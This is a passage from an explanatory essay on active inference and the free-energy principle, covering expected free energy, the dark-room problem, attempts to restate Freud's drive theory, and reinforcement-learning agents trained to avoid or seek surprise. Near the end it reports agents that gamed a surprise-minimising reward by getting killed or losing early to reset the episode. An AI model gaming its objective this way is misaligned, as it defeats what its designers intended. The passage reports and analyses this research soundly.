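Suppose an agent has to live off one of two boxes. One is full of food and the other is empty, and opening either box permanently locks the other. A note in the next room identifies the full one. Under the agent's fixed expectations, a day of being fed has a surprisal of 1 bit, a day of hunger 6 bits, and the trip to fetch the note 3 bits.

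If the agent guesses, it averages (1 + 6) / 2 = 3.5 bits of surprise a day. If it fetches the note, it incurs 3 bits once, plus 1 bit a day. Over one day, guessing totals 3.5 bits and fetching the note totals 4, so an agent that plans only one day ahead guesses. Over two days the totals are 7 and 5, so an agent that plans two days ahead fetches the note, even without a separate drive to seek information.

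This works because the agent already expects to be fed, and the note helps it fulfil that expectation. Without that expectation, the agent would settle for whatever it could predict. In the three-room world, such an agent would never make up for the 3 bits of surprise from its first look at the puzzle room, however long it stayed, because its surprise in the dark room was already as low as possible.

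### A score for plans

Seth and colleagues say that a far-sighted agent minimises *expected free energy*, a score for plans in which lower is better. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, give the usual definition for a single future step:

G(π) = the average of log₂ [q(s|π) / p̃(o, s)]

Here π is the plan, a sequence of actions, and s and o are the hidden state and the observation, as before. The agent's belief about the hidden state if it follows the plan, before it has looked, is q(s|π). The term p̃(o, s) is a copy of the agent's model that the designer has biased towards what the agent should want, and the tilde marks the bias. The average runs over the states and observations that the agent expects under the plan.

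If the agent draws accurate conclusions from what it sees, the biased model equals p̃(o) × q(s|o). The first factor is how strongly the agent prefers the observation, expressed as a probability, and the second is its belief about the hidden state after looking. Substituting this splits the score in two:

G(π) = the average of −log₂ p̃(o) − the average of log₂ [q(s|o) / q(s|π)]

The first part is surprisal measured against the agent's preferences, so it is low for plans that lead to preferred outcomes. The second part is the expected information gain, which is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's beliefs after and before looking, and is never negative. The formula subtracts this part, so plans from which the agent expects to learn more get a better score.

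### Where the information gain comes from

Millidge and colleagues asked what happens if one takes ordinary variational free energy and simply applies it to observations that haven't arrived yet. Ordinary free energy compares the model with the agent's belief *after* an observation. Keeping that belief and averaging over the observations the agent expects gives what they call the free energy of the future:

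FEF(π) = the average of log₂ [q(s|o) / p̃(o, s)]

This differs from expected free energy only above the fraction line, where q(s|o) replaces q(s|π). Subtracting one formula from the other cancels p̃(o, s) and leaves the average of log₂ [q(s|o) / q(s|π)], which is the information gain. So

expected free energy = free energy of the future − information gain

The exploratory term appears because the definition uses the agent's belief before an observation, whereas ordinary free energy uses its belief afterwards. Millidge and colleagues conclude that minimising free energy into the future "requires no commitment to exploratory behaviour".

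They also argue that the plain extension discourages exploration. It can also be written as the average of −log₂ p̃(o|s) plus the information gain, so the more the agent expects to learn, the higher the quantity it is trying to minimise. Ordinary free energy contains the same information term, which is useful in perception because it stops the agent from changing its mind too much over one odd observation. When the agent uses this term to decide where to go, it counts against any place that would change the agent's mind.

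The plain extension is never smaller than expected surprisal, just as variational free energy is never smaller than surprisal. But expected free energy is normally below expected surprisal, unless the agent's inferences are poor. An agent can also lower its expected free energy by learning more, without lowering surprisal at all. It is therefore misleading to describe an agent that minimises expected free energy as only minimising surprise over a longer period.

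The information gain already appears in the score for one future step, although Seth and colleagues wrote that the exploratory terms "only arise when performing inference over temporally extended sequences". The plain extension has no such reward even when summed over a hundred steps, at least under the usual simplification, which scores each step separately. That simplification also rules out the reasoning of the agent with the two boxes, which must consider that it will know more tomorrow. Millidge and colleagues suspect that the best possible exploration requires a model of several connected steps and of learning itself. Their result therefore does not refute the argument about long horizons in cases like the boxes, where information has a later use.

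### The three rooms at the first look

The three-room world shows how much the subtraction achieves. In the first case, the agent's preferences equal its own predictions, so its only preference is to see what it expects to see.

The first look still produces 0 bits of surprisal in the dark room and 3 bits in each of the others. The agent has nothing to learn in the dark room, and it learns no lasting fact about the static room from a static signal, so the information gain is 0 in both. In the puzzle room, the agent learns from the signal which of eight possible puzzle rooms it is in. Its belief in the right answer rises from 1/8 to 1, an information gain of log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

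The plain extension gives 0 for the dark room and 3 for both the static room and the puzzle room. Expected free energy also gives 0 for the dark room and 3 for the static room, but it subtracts the information gain from the puzzle room's score, leaving 3 − 3 = 0. This makes the puzzle room only as good as the dark room, so an agent already in the dark room has no reason to leave.

To get the agent out of the dark room, the designer also has to change its preferences. If they are flat, the agent gives each of the nine possible signals a preferred probability of 1/9. Every signal then has a surprisal of log₂ 9, about 3.17 bits, relative to the preferences. Expected free energy is 3.17 bits for the dark and static rooms and 3.17 − 3 = 0.17 bits for the puzzle room, so the agent chooses the puzzle room.

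| Room | Plain extension, preferences equal predictions | Expected free energy, preferences equal predictions | Expected free energy, flat preferences | Expected free energy, flat preferences, puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0 | 0 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Static | 3 | 3 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Puzzle | 3 | 0 | 0.17 | 3.17 |

The advantage lasts for only one look, because once the agent knows the signal, the information gain is zero and all three rooms score 3.17. If its preferences equal its predictions, the solved puzzle room and the dark room tie at 0. The agent may then return to the dark room and stay there, since its objective does not penalise this. A richer world would keep it exploring for longer, but only until it had nothing left to learn.

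### Replies and later derivations

Millidge and colleagues proposed their own objective, the free energy of the expected future. It measures the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it wants, and it contains the same information gain. It also subtracts the randomness of the observations themselves, which has the awkward effect of rewarding the agent for watching static. With flat preferences, the static and puzzle rooms both score 0.17 at the first look, because both offer eight equally likely signals. After the agent has solved the puzzle, that room's score rises to 3.17 while the static room's stays at 0.17, so the agent watches static from then on.

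In *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (2021), Millidge, Seth and Buckley turned this into a general distinction. An *evidence objective* makes preferred observations as probable as possible on average, which is the same as minimising surprisal relative to preferences. A *divergence objective* makes the spread of expected observations match the spread of preferred ones. If an agent's preferences have two peaks, an evidence objective sends it to the higher peak, while a divergence objective has it visit both. Only the divergence objective rewards information gain. So a year after co-writing the letter, the three researchers held that information-seeking does not come from minimising expected surprise.

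They also offered some evidence from human behaviour. When one option pays off 90% of the time and another 10%, people often pick the worse one about a tenth of the time, although always picking the better one would earn more. A divergence objective predicts this matching. But other explanations are possible, and the result doesn't show that people seek information.

Other defenders of expected free energy justify it differently. In *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) describe two complementary objectives, variational free energy for fitting the model to past observations and expected free energy for scoring future actions. They start from systems that persist and return to a typical range of states after a disturbance, and treat that range as the system's preferences. Under their assumptions, such a system's most likely actions minimise expected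 free energy. Millidge and colleagues object that this kind of argument still leaves unexplained why an agent should minimise the quantity the argument starts from. The argument also covers only systems that already persist, so it gives an engineer little help in choosing preferences for a new one.

The formulas for expected free energy may not all describe the same quantity. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) looked for a single definition from which all the formulas follow. According to the paper's 2024 preprint, one candidate yields all of them, but nobody has justified it and it permits only some preferences. The other candidate has a justification but yields only two of the formulas.

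The most direct answer to the 2020 criticism came in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025, restated in a June 2026 version). It proves that an agent can plan by minimising ordinary variational free energy and still lower its expected free energy, provided that the designer adds suitable *epistemic priors* to its model. These are extra factors that make informative plans more probable from the start. The agent then minimises the expected free energy of its plans plus a penalty for changing its beliefs. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the method to agents that also learn how their world works, and adds a correction because the basic formula rewards the agent for acting at random.

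This shows that curiosity is compatible with minimising ordinary free energy, but not that minimising free energy produces it, because the designer put the curiosity into the model beforehand. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) makes a similar objection, that desired outcomes are not prior knowledge and don't belong among the agent's beliefs. It replaces the priors with a constraint on information, so that the drive to explore can switch off when the constraint is satisfied. This is sensible engineering, and it makes clear that someone chose the requirement.

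### One parameter between curiosity and the dark room

Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2024), in *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, built an agent that explores or stays put depending on a single number. The agent's memory is a graph of belief states, with no neural network, and the agent strengthens the links that led to correct predictions. It receives no outside reward. It first learns how its world works in a "wandering" phase, and then the researchers give it a goal.

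For the wandering phase, Pazem and colleagues let the agent prefer whatever is probable under its own model, averaged over the actions it might take. The expected free energy of an action then reduces to the divergence between the next state predicted for that action and the next state predicted on average. They call this an information gain, but it measures how much an action reveals about the next state, not how much the agent learns from an observation. Minimising it favours actions with ordinary results, which they point out leads to the dark-room problem.

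For example, suppose an agent in the corner of a grid can choose left, right, up or down, but walls block it from moving left or down, so those two choices leave it where it is. If it chooses all four equally often, it stays put half the time and reaches each neighbouring square a quarter of the time. With natural logarithms, an action that keeps it in the corner scores ln 2, about 0.69, and one that moves it out scores ln 4, about 1.39.

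The agent turns scores into probabilities by giving each action a weight of e^(ζ × score), where ζ is the scaling parameter. At ζ = −1, the usual sign in active inference, the agent stays in the corner with probability 2/3. This makes staying more typical of the agent, so a second calculation gives 4/5 and a third gives 8/9. At ζ = +1, the first calculation gives 1/3, so the agent tends to leave.

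Pazem and colleagues' remedy is to make ζ positive while the agent wanders. It then seeks high expected free energy, the reverse of what the theory prescribes. (Strictly, the score is also zero in a place where every action produces the same random results, so with a negative ζ the agent might equally settle in front of static.)

The experiments used a grid of nine squares, with 30 agents for each setting and 40,000 episodes of 80 steps. The main measure was how many observations in a row an agent predicted correctly during training. Agents that acted at random averaged about 60. Wandering agents did best at ζ = +1 and agents with a goal at ζ = −3, with runs of up to 69. At ζ = +3, the figure was 50 for wandering agents and 28 for agents with a goal.

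Pazem and colleagues suggest that the agents with a run of 28 had no incentive to leave a region they could predict. That is possible, but such agents should have had long runs of correct predictions, so the low figure needs further explanation. They did not run the dark-room setting, since they tried wandering agents only from 0 to +3. The dark room here follows from the formula, but nobody has yet observed it in an agent.

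The experiment gives better evidence for the benefits of wandering. When the researchers made trained agents act at random, so that none could stick to its favourite squares, the middle half of the wandering agents predicted between 36 and 40 steps in a row, compared with 25 to 39 for agents trained on the goal. However, the wandering agents took 28,000 episodes to reach runs of 65, while the others took 17,500.

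### Agents that learn with neural networks

Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, observed a network-based agent getting stuck. The agent sees an image of a shape and has to drag the shape across the bottom line near the correct corner. The reward depends on where the shape crosses, and the agent loses 1 point if the shape hasn't crossed after 50 steps. Over 500,000 training steps, a standard reinforcement-learning agent collected about 50,000 points, and agents acting at random ended at about −7,000.

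The agent that minimised expected free energy almost always chose "down". It learned to predict the effect of "down" well but stayed uncertain about the other actions, which it rarely tried. Going straight down avoids the penalty but earns nothing on average, because shapes start on the left as often as on the right. An otherwise identical agent that only maximised reward kept using left and right, and solved the task. In another run, Champion and colleagues trained agents on reward alone for 200,000 steps and then added the information term at 1% of its full weight. Even at that weight, the term sharply reduced the reward the agents collected.

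A plus sign in Champion and colleagues' formula causes this behaviour, which resembles the dark room except that the agent repeats an action instead of hiding. The sign comes before the divergence between beliefs before and after looking, so the agent minimises what it would maximise under the standard definition. It behaves much as one would expect from Millidge and colleagues' plain extension. Champion and colleagues also tried variants, including one that rewarded a fall in uncertainty, but that one crashed partway through training. Their results are good evidence that a penalty on learning can trap a trained agent, but they are little guide to agents with the usual sign. In the 2024 journal version, they still call the right formulation of the term an open question.

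In *Inference of Affordances and Active Motor Control in Simulated Agents*, Scholz, Otte and colleagues (2022) deliberately penalised uncertainty. Their score is the predicted uncertainty, multiplied by an adjustable weight, plus the distance from a desired state. The simulated agent steers around obstacles and prefers routes that lead to its goal with high certainty. It doesn't sit still, because that wouldn't bring it to the goal, so the penalty affects only how it travels.

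Other learned agents do explore well. *R-AIF* (2024) reports that its active-inference agents beat leading alternatives in total reward, stability and success rate on robot-control tasks. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) cites several experiments in which the information term made agents resolve their uncertainty before pursuing reward. Agents that minimise "expected free energy" therefore include some that seek the unknown, some that avoid it and one that pressed "down" until training ended. To predict which kind an agent will be, one has to know the sign and weight of its information term.

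### Rollercoasters and poems

*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* also offers a reason to include the term. It argues that expected free energy approximates the behaviour of an ideal reward-seeking agent, which values information for what it can later do with it. On this view, information gain is a convenient stand-in for later usefulness. This explanation fits the note about the boxes, which the agent needs in order to eat.

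In the puzzle room, the information term is a less reliable guide to what is useful, because the agent goes to look even though the answer has no use. This may make the term better at describing animals. Harlow's monkeys took apart a puzzle for no reward, and an agent with an information term might do the same, though it should lose interest once it had learned how the fastenings worked.

Sun and Firestone asked about rollercoasters and poetry, which don't seem to help people predict or achieve anything even in the long run. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain these in detail, but defend it on the grounds that the free-energy principle is only a framework, which leaves the question open. Someone who rides the same rollercoaster for the tenth time learns very little about it, and the ride does nothing for their other predictions. Planning further ahead doesn't explain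 why they ride again, because what they learn won't be useful later either.

Defenders of the theory could assume that the rider has a preference for steep drops. This repeats the reply that organisms have fixed expectations about themselves, and it is again hard to tell such expectations from desires. Defenders could instead assume that the rider is still learning something. That is plausible for poems, since readers do find new things in old ones, but less plausible for a favourite song, which many people enjoy most when they know every note.

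## Attempts to restate Freud's theory in terms of free energy

Freud called mental energy "free" when it moves easily from one idea to another, as in dreams, and "bound" when the mind holds it in check, as in ordinary waking thought. Since 2010, several neuroscientists and psychoanalysts, including Friston, have argued that Freud's free energy and Friston's are closely related or the same. If they are right, Freud's tension has a formula, which might settle whether the target for tension should be zero or a constant level.

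### What Freud and Friston took from Helmholtz

Both theories descend from Helmholtz, but from different parts of his work. Freud's teachers took up his physics. In 1847, Helmholtz argued that nothing can produce movement without using up an equal amount of energy, which ruled out the popular idea that an inexhaustible "vital force" keeps organisms going. As a swing rises, its energy of movement becomes stored energy, and as it falls, the stored energy becomes movement again. The total stays the same, apart from losses to friction. Physicists later called the two forms kinetic and potential energy. *The Epistemological Foundations of Freud's Energetics Model* (Tran The, Magistretti and Ansermet, 2018) describes how Breuer applied this distinction to nervous energy, which he thought could be at rest or in motion.

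The conservation of energy doesn't support a drive towards zero, or even a constancy principle. A frictionless swing keeps its total energy without any correction, whereas a body has to work to stay at 37 °C and can fail. Energy that leaves the nervous system still exists elsewhere, so the law is compatible with a mind that stores its excitation and with one that discharges it.

Friston drew on Helmholtz's theory of perception, which dates from the 1860s and holds that the brain infers what caused its sensations. In 1995, Peter Dayan and colleagues published a model of this kind of inference, called the Helmholtz machine. Someone could accept this theory of perception and reject everything Freud believed about nervous energy, or accept Freud's beliefs and reject the theory, so Helmholtz's influence on both Freud and Friston is weak evidence that their theories agree.

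### One word for different quantities

Helmholtz also introduced the terms "free" and "bound" energy into physics, in 1882. In thermodynamics, free energy is the part of a system's energy that is available for work:

free energy = total energy − temperature × entropy

Here entropy has its physical sense, and free energy is in joules. Rearranging the definition of variational free energy gives a formula of the same shape:

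F = the average of −log₂ p(o, s) − the entropy of the guess q(s)

In the earlier example of a noise that came from either the cat or the wind, if an agent thinks both causes are equally likely, the first term is 3.21 bits and the second is 1 bit, so F is 2.21 bits. Natural logarithms would give F in nats instead of bits, but neither is a unit of energy like the joule.

Thermodynamic and variational free energy can move in opposite directions. A well-fed animal in familiar surroundings has little variational free energy but plenty of thermodynamic free energy, which it stores in its fat and muscles and needs to stay alive. A starving animal has much less thermodynamic free energy and, if it still expects to be fed, much more variational free energy.

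Freud's excitation also differs from surprisal. Suppose someone lives beside a church whose bells ring at noon every day. The bells are a strong stimulus but cause almost no surprisal. If they fail to ring one day, stimulation is weak and surprisal is high. A mind that reduced surprisal would therefore prefer the bells, even though silence would reduce its excitation.

The psychoanalyst Gustaw Sikora (2022), in *An economic model of the drives from Friston's free energy perspective*, points out another difference. Helmholtz's free energy is available for work, but Freud defined a drive as a demand on the mind for work. Sikora thinks Friston's version fits better, because a mismatch between expectation and reality requires the organism to change one or the other. The two are similar in this respect, but a thermostat's error also requires a response, so the similarity doesn't show that they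 are the same quantity.

### The ego as a brain network

Carhart-Harris and Friston (2010), in *The default-mode, ego-functions and free-energy*, make the strongest claim of equivalence. They write that minimising Freud's "sums of excitation" is "exactly the same" as minimising squared prediction error, assuming that neurons encode the error in their activity. But in their theory, other neurons encode predictions and must be active to suppress the errors. They also note that much of the brain's energy goes to spontaneous activity. A brain without prediction error could therefore still have plenty of excitation.

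They quote a passage from Freud's 1924 essay on masochism and call it his principle of constancy. In the passage, Freud describes the mind's purpose as reducing excitation "to nothing", or at least keeping it as low as possible. His formula no longer included keeping excitation at a constant level, and in the same essay he assigned the Nirvana principle to the death drives. The quotation therefore supports a target of zero excitation better than a constant one.

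Carhart-Harris and Friston's main proposal concerns Freud's distinction between the *primary process*, dreamlike thinking in which energy is free, and the *secondary process*, waking thinking in which it is bound. Freud assigned the first to the id, the unconscious part of the mind, and the second to the ego. They suggest that energy becomes bound when higher brain areas predict the activity of lower ones and so suppress their prediction errors. They associate the ego with the *default-mode network*, a group of brain regions that are more active when people rest or think about themselves than during tasks that require attention to the outside world.

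Part of their evidence comes from brain development and injury. The network's front and rear regions are not connected in infants, and their connections strengthen during childhood, as one might expect of the ego. Damage to the front region impairs impulse control. When people with post-traumatic stress disorder recalled distressing memories, the front region became less active and the medial temporal lobes, which are involved in memory and emotion, became more active.

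The rest of the evidence comes from states in which the ego seems to lose control: dreaming sleep, early psychosis, hallucinogenic drug use and the "aura" that precedes some epileptic seizures. People in these states report similar experiences, such as a feeling that time is endless, sudden dread or a sense that the self is dissolving. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers recorded from electrodes inside patients' brains and found bursts of strong, often slow activity in the medial temporal lobes and nearby regions. In psychotic patients, the bursts were strongest when symptoms were worst and absent when symptoms went away. In some patients, they appeared when an interviewer brought up emotional memories and stopped when the patient did arithmetic.

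These findings make it plausible that higher regions normally restrain lower ones. They are weaker evidence about free energy, because Carhart-Harris and Friston propose that the bursts are a sign of free energy but do not calculate it for any patient. They also report a problem with identifying the ego with the network, since connections within the network change little in sleep, sedation or coma, when one would expect the ego to be weak or absent. They reply that the change is in the network's exchange with regions involved in attention to the outside world.

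Their account of binding also differs from Freud's in that bound energy is not stored. For Freud, the ego can store this energy and use it later. In their account, when the agent that heard the noise works out that the cat is the likelier cause, its free energy falls by 0.21 bits, from 2.21 to 2, and none of that is kept.

### Drives without a death drive

Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist also trained as a psychoanalyst, wanted to replace Freud's theory of the drives because he thought its biology was wrong. After publishing a paper with Friston in 2018, he proposed a theory of pleasure in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (Solms, 2019). According to this theory, when an organism is in a situation it has not predicted, it feels a fall in expected uncertainty as pleasure and a rise as unpleasure.

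This suggests why rising sexual tension can be pleasant, a question Freud left open in 1924. The excitement may rise while the person becomes more confident of satisfaction. The formula has more trouble explaining why people in Eder and colleagues' experiment pressed the button for a random shock, unless they were mainly looking forward to finding out what it was like.

*Revision of Drive Theory* (Solms, 2022) equates the energy of the drives with variational free energy. It also replaces Freud's two groups of drives with many, seven of them emotional, including rage, fear, care and play. Solms holds that all the drives preserve the individual or the species, and that "there is no death drive at work in the mind". Every drive is *homeostatic*, meaning that it works to return the organism to a setpoint, and so resists the drift towards disorder.

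Solms also thinks that homeostasis is the mechanism behind neuronal inertia, the tendency toward zero excitation that Freud described in his 1895 *Project*. He finds it ironic that Freud's death drive grew out of this principle, since homeostasis keeps organisms alive. In effect, he keeps zero as the goal but changes the quantity that should reach it, much as Keramati and Gutkin did when they defined drive as distance from a setpoint. Goldstein (1990), in *Freud's Theories in the Light of Far-from-Equilibrium Research*, had already traced the Nirvana principle to nineteenth-century physics, in which systems tend toward equilibrium. He recommended models of systems that maintain themselves far from equilibrium.

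Restating Freud's theory in terms of free energy doesn't entirely remove the attraction of a state without tension. In *Reply to Commentaries* (2022), Solms distinguishes needs from drives. A need becomes a drive when the person feels it. Regulating blood pressure is only a need, because the body does it without involving the mind. By this definition, a drug that stops someone from feeling hungry ends the drive but leaves the need. Someone who sought only to reduce their drives could take the drug instead of eating, much as an agent meant to heat a room can hold a candle to its thermometer instead.

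### Solms's critics

The *Journal of the American Psychoanalytic Association* published two critical commentaries with Solms's reply. *What Does Neuroscience Offer Psychoanalysis?* (2022), by Alan Sugarman, objects to explaining the mind through the brain at all. In the passages that Solms quotes, Sugarman argues that neuroscientific concepts explain "brain functioning, not mental functioning", and that the mathematics can only be a metaphor. He also argues that the new definition of drive has no advantage, because it amounts to adaptation, which psychoanalysts already attribute to the ego.

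Solms answers that Freud thought it necessary to borrow from biology, and that entropy and related concepts describe both mind and brain. Freud's approval shows only that the project is faithful to him, not that the borrowing works. Solms's better answer is that prediction error measures how much work the mind has to do, which is how Freud defined a drive. He adds that prediction plays much the same role in computational neuroscience as "wish" does in Freud's theory. Sun and Firestone suspected something similar when they asked whether the free-energy theory's optimistic predictions were desires under another name.

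Paul Schwartz, whose commentary (2022) is also called *Revision of Drive Theory*, accuses Solms of confusing variational free energy with thermodynamic free energy. He quotes Friston's statement that the only link between the two is mathematical. Solms replies that he relies on this mathematical link, because the physicist Edwin Jaynes showed in 1957 that thermodynamic entropy is an application of information entropy. But the same equation can describe different things, such as a swing and an electrical circuit. Jaynes's result connects two kinds of entropy, but it does not establish whether an organism's surprise is the quantity that Freud called excitation.

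Kernberg (2022), in *A note on Mark Solms's paper*, agrees with Solms that the basic motives are homeostatic, but thinks that people combine them into two larger motives, one towards other people and one against them, which correspond to Freud's libido and aggression. Sikora objects that Solms has merged drives with needs and feelings, whereas Freud insisted that a drive can never become conscious. He considers Solms's theory an alternative to Freud's. This seems right, since a theory without unconscious drives or a death drive keeps little of what Freud meant by "drive".

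### The death drive as a breakdown

Sikora wants to keep the death drive, and starts from what he calls a paradox. A body stays alive by keeping its free energy low, but a mind that always kept its tension low would never develop. He therefore regards the Nirvana principle as a force against life. This resembles the dark-room problem, with mental development in place of exploration.

Sikora's solution uses *cathexis*, the psychoanalytic term for investing a person or idea with energy so that it matters to us, and *decathexis*, the withdrawal of that investment. The French analyst André Green had identified the death drive with withdrawal, or "unbinding". Bernard Penot, also a French analyst, held that people need both processes, because a mind without cathexis would be chaotic and one without decathexis would stagnate. Mourning, for example, requires a person to give up an attachment before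 forming new ones. In Friston's terms, Sikora compares cathexis to acting to confirm an expectation, and decathexis to revising it.

What analysts call the death drive is then a severe imbalance between the two. Sikora's example of too much cathexis is a patient who can't revise an old fantasy and so pressures the analyst into playing a part from it. The opposite imbalance produces a fragmented, chaotic mental life. In either case, the patient isn't being drawn towards zero tension. Sikora also notes that an illusion can lower free energy by making an expectation seem true, so a mind could reduce its free energy and still be seriously out of touch with reality.

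Mellor (2026), in *A matter of psychic life and death*, applies this idea to psychosis. He suggests that the death drive appears when the mind can no longer alternate properly between binding free energy and unbinding outdated models, for instance because trauma has overloaded it. His first example is Elyn Saks, who has schizophrenia and recalls in her memoir that she felt as a child that she was dissolving like a sandcastle. Mellor calls this state "arrested unbinding", a confusing term because he describes a mind that can't stop disintegrating. His second example is Daniel Paul Schreber, the subject of a case study by Freud. Schreber believed that he was in direct communication with God and saw connections everywhere. Mellor calls this state "interminable binding", in which the mind can't let go of any connection.

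The proposal explains why the death drive could look so different from one patient to another, but it may be too broad, because if both too much and too little binding count as the death drive, nearly any serious disturbance will fit. Mellor considers the objection that he has only put old ideas into new words. He replies that Friston's theory describes more exactly what the patient has lost, which is the ability to test and update beliefs with suitable precision. This exactness would be an advantage if someone measured the precision, which determined how far the agent revised its expectation in the earlier blood-sugar calculation. But Mellor's evidence is a memoir and a case study from 1911, and precision can't be measured from either.

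The agreement between these writers is also weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. Solms edited Sikora's paper for the journal, and Mellor and Tran The were among its reviewers.

### How closely the terms correspond

| Freud's term | Nearest formal counterpart | Match | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation | Prediction error | Partial | Strong stimulation can be fully expected |
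| Binding | Lowering variational free energy | Partial | Freud's energy changes form, while free energy falls |
| Constancy | A setpoint, or a fixed expectation about the body | Close | Freud rarely said what the level should be |
| Zero tension | Zero prediction error | Partial | A busy, well-fed animal can have almost no error |
| Life drives | Expected information gain | Partial | Both can raise tension, but learning is not sexual union |
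| Death as a goal | None | Absent | An organism that expects to live finds dying highly surprising |

Free energy minimization most closely matches the principle of constancy, which gives the least support to a death drive of Freud's three principles. The life drives are harder to fit into the theory. Solms treats all drives as homeostatic, but Freud's life drives introduce new tension, much as an agent that seeks information accepts surprise it could have avoided.

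Freud thought that each organism wards off accidents so that it can die in its own way. A modeller could reproduce this behaviour by giving an agent a fixed expectation of ageing and dying on schedule. The agent would then minimise its surprise by avoiding accidents and dying as expected. The free-energy formula equally permits an agent that expects to live, so it can't settle whether Freud was right.

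### Whether the translations predict anything new

Connolly and van Deventer (2017) argue in *Hierarchical Recursive Organization and the Free Energy Principle* that the free-energy principle constrains the mind, but that the mind also follows principles of its own. They compare this to a waltz, which determines the dancers' steps but emerges from what the dancers do. The limits of the human body rule out some dances but don't determine which one the couple will choose. Their argument is a reason not to expect too much from restating Freud's theory in terms of free energy.

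Carhart-Harris and Friston do suggest new tests. For example, if higher regions lose control in dreaming sleep or under hallucinogens, activity from the emotional regions should reach visual areas that it normally doesn't reach. Freud's theory made no such prediction, but a neuroscientist could make it without having read Freud. Carhart-Harris and Friston concede that the biology doesn't depend on the Freudian framework, which may eventually "dissolve naturally".

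Solms's theory of pleasure differs more directly from Freud's. If church bells began to ring more quietly but at random times, Freud's 1920 theory would predict less unpleasure, because there is less excitation. Solms's would predict more unpleasure if the listener became less certain about when the bells would ring. An experimenter could vary loudness and predictability separately and ask people how they felt. A result in Solms's favour would support his use of free energy, but it would also be evidence that Freud had chosen the wrong quantity.

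Freud thought the death drive was at work in every living thing. In Sikora and Mellor's version, it is a breakdown caused by overload, so people whose minds have never been overloaded should not show signs of it. *"Death drive" scientifically reconsidered* (2022) goes further and argues that there is no such drive, only a group of illnesses caused by trauma. Mellor cites a review that links childhood trauma to psychosis. This link fits both accounts, but the review doesn't test whether binding and unbinding have broken down. To test that, researchers could compare how quickly people with and without childhood trauma give up an expectation after it stops coming true.

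## Trained agents rewarded for avoiding or seeking surprise

Engineers can use surprise as an *intrinsic reward*, which an agent computes from its own predictions or learning rather than from an outside task. The dark-room argument predicts that an agent penalized for surprise will settle somewhere quiet. Researchers usually call an agent curious if it is rewarded for surprise instead. They have trained both kinds in video games, mazes and simulated robots, and the results match the predictions only in some environments.

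### An agent that loses reward for surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, turned Friston's idea into a training method, whose name is short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". The agent begins each episode with an empty record of the states it has seen. At every step, the method does the following:

1. The agent acts, and the world moves to a new state.
2. A simple probability model, fitted to the states in the record, gives the new state a probability. The agent's reward is the logarithm of that probability.
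3. The method adds the new state to the record and fits the model again.

In Tetris, the model tracks how often each of the board's 40 cells was filled, as a share of past boards. A cell that was full in one of ten past boards adds ln 0.9 (about −0.11) to the reward if it is empty on the next board, and ln 0.1 (about −2.30) if it is full. The reward is the sum over all the cells. If the cell then stays full, its share rises and the penalty shrinks, so the agent can get used to almost any board that stays the same.

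The policy receives the model's current parameters as well as the state of the world, so it can learn that an action now will make later states more familiar. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in changeable weather. Building a shelter is unfamiliar at first, but conditions inside it are then more predictable than the weather outside.

After 3,000 rounds of training, a Tetris agent rewarded for avoiding surprise played almost perfectly and never lost, although it received no points for clearing rows. It did as well as an agent rewarded for not losing. Under the same surprise-avoiding reward, agents learned to dodge fireballs in two scenarios from the shooting game *Doom*, and a simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge. Agents rewarded for novelty piled up increasingly varied patterns of blocks in Tetris, and humanoids given the same reward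 jumped off the cliff.

Berseth and colleagues deliberately chose worlds that constantly disturb the agent, so it cannot rest. In Tetris, pieces keep falling whatever the agent does, so a full board can't stay as it is, and the most repeatable boards are the low ones that a good player maintains. Ashby's homeostat likewise moved only when something disturbed it.

### What the same agent does in a quiet world

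Berseth and colleagues measured how unstable an environment is by comparing the entropy of the states reached under different policies. In Tetris, an agent rewarded for novelty raised entropy by only 1.5 compared with random play, because random play already produced nearly as much variety as the game allows. The surprise-avoiding agent lowered it by 11.9. In the Atari game *Berzerk*, the novelty-seeking agent raised entropy by 17.2, while the surprise-avoiding agent lowered it by only 2.9. Berseth and colleagues therefore expected their surprise-avoiding method to do poorly on most Atari games.

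In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) trained a surprise-avoiding agent for 10 million steps in a maze where nothing else moved. It learned to stand still. In a second world, where butterflies moved at random, the same kind of agent hunted them down, because each catch left one fewer moving thing. This took skill on a large map. The reward rule was the same in both worlds, so the agents behaved differently because only the second world required them to act to get a predictable view.

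Standing still in the maze is about as close to a dark room as a trained agent has come. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) ran SMiRL in the smaller maze 15 times, and even in its best stretches it found the exit in only 1% of episodes. That figure alone does not show that the agent was resting, because an agent moving at random never found the exit. Hugessen and colleagues provide better evidence, because they watched their agent's behaviour and measured less surprise than random movement produced.

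Friston's reply to the dark-room argument does not apply to SMiRL. As Furutanpey and Dustdar point out, the reply relies on expectations that the animal already has, and SMiRL starts every episode with none. SMiRL resembles the three-room agent that learned to expect darkness after enough dark signals. A designer can supply expectations by filling SMiRL's record in advance. When Berseth and colleagues started a Tetris agent with a record of checkerboard patterns, it tried to build a checkerboard.

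#### Ending the episode early

Some agents avoided surprise by ending the game early. In *Doom*, they learned to get killed as soon as possible, which returned them to the familiar start, so Berseth and colleagues had to make the player invulnerable during training. In *Tetris*, agents quickly stacked pieces into a single tower and lost, so the researchers emptied the board after each loss and let the episode continue. The reward in *Tetris* can never be above zero, which gives the agent a further reason to end the game, as the per-step penalty did for the earlier agent.

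The Tetris agent's record of never losing therefore depended on a change to the rules. Under the original rules, an agent that avoided surprise could lose quickly even in a constantly changing environment.

#### Accepting surprise now to avoid it later

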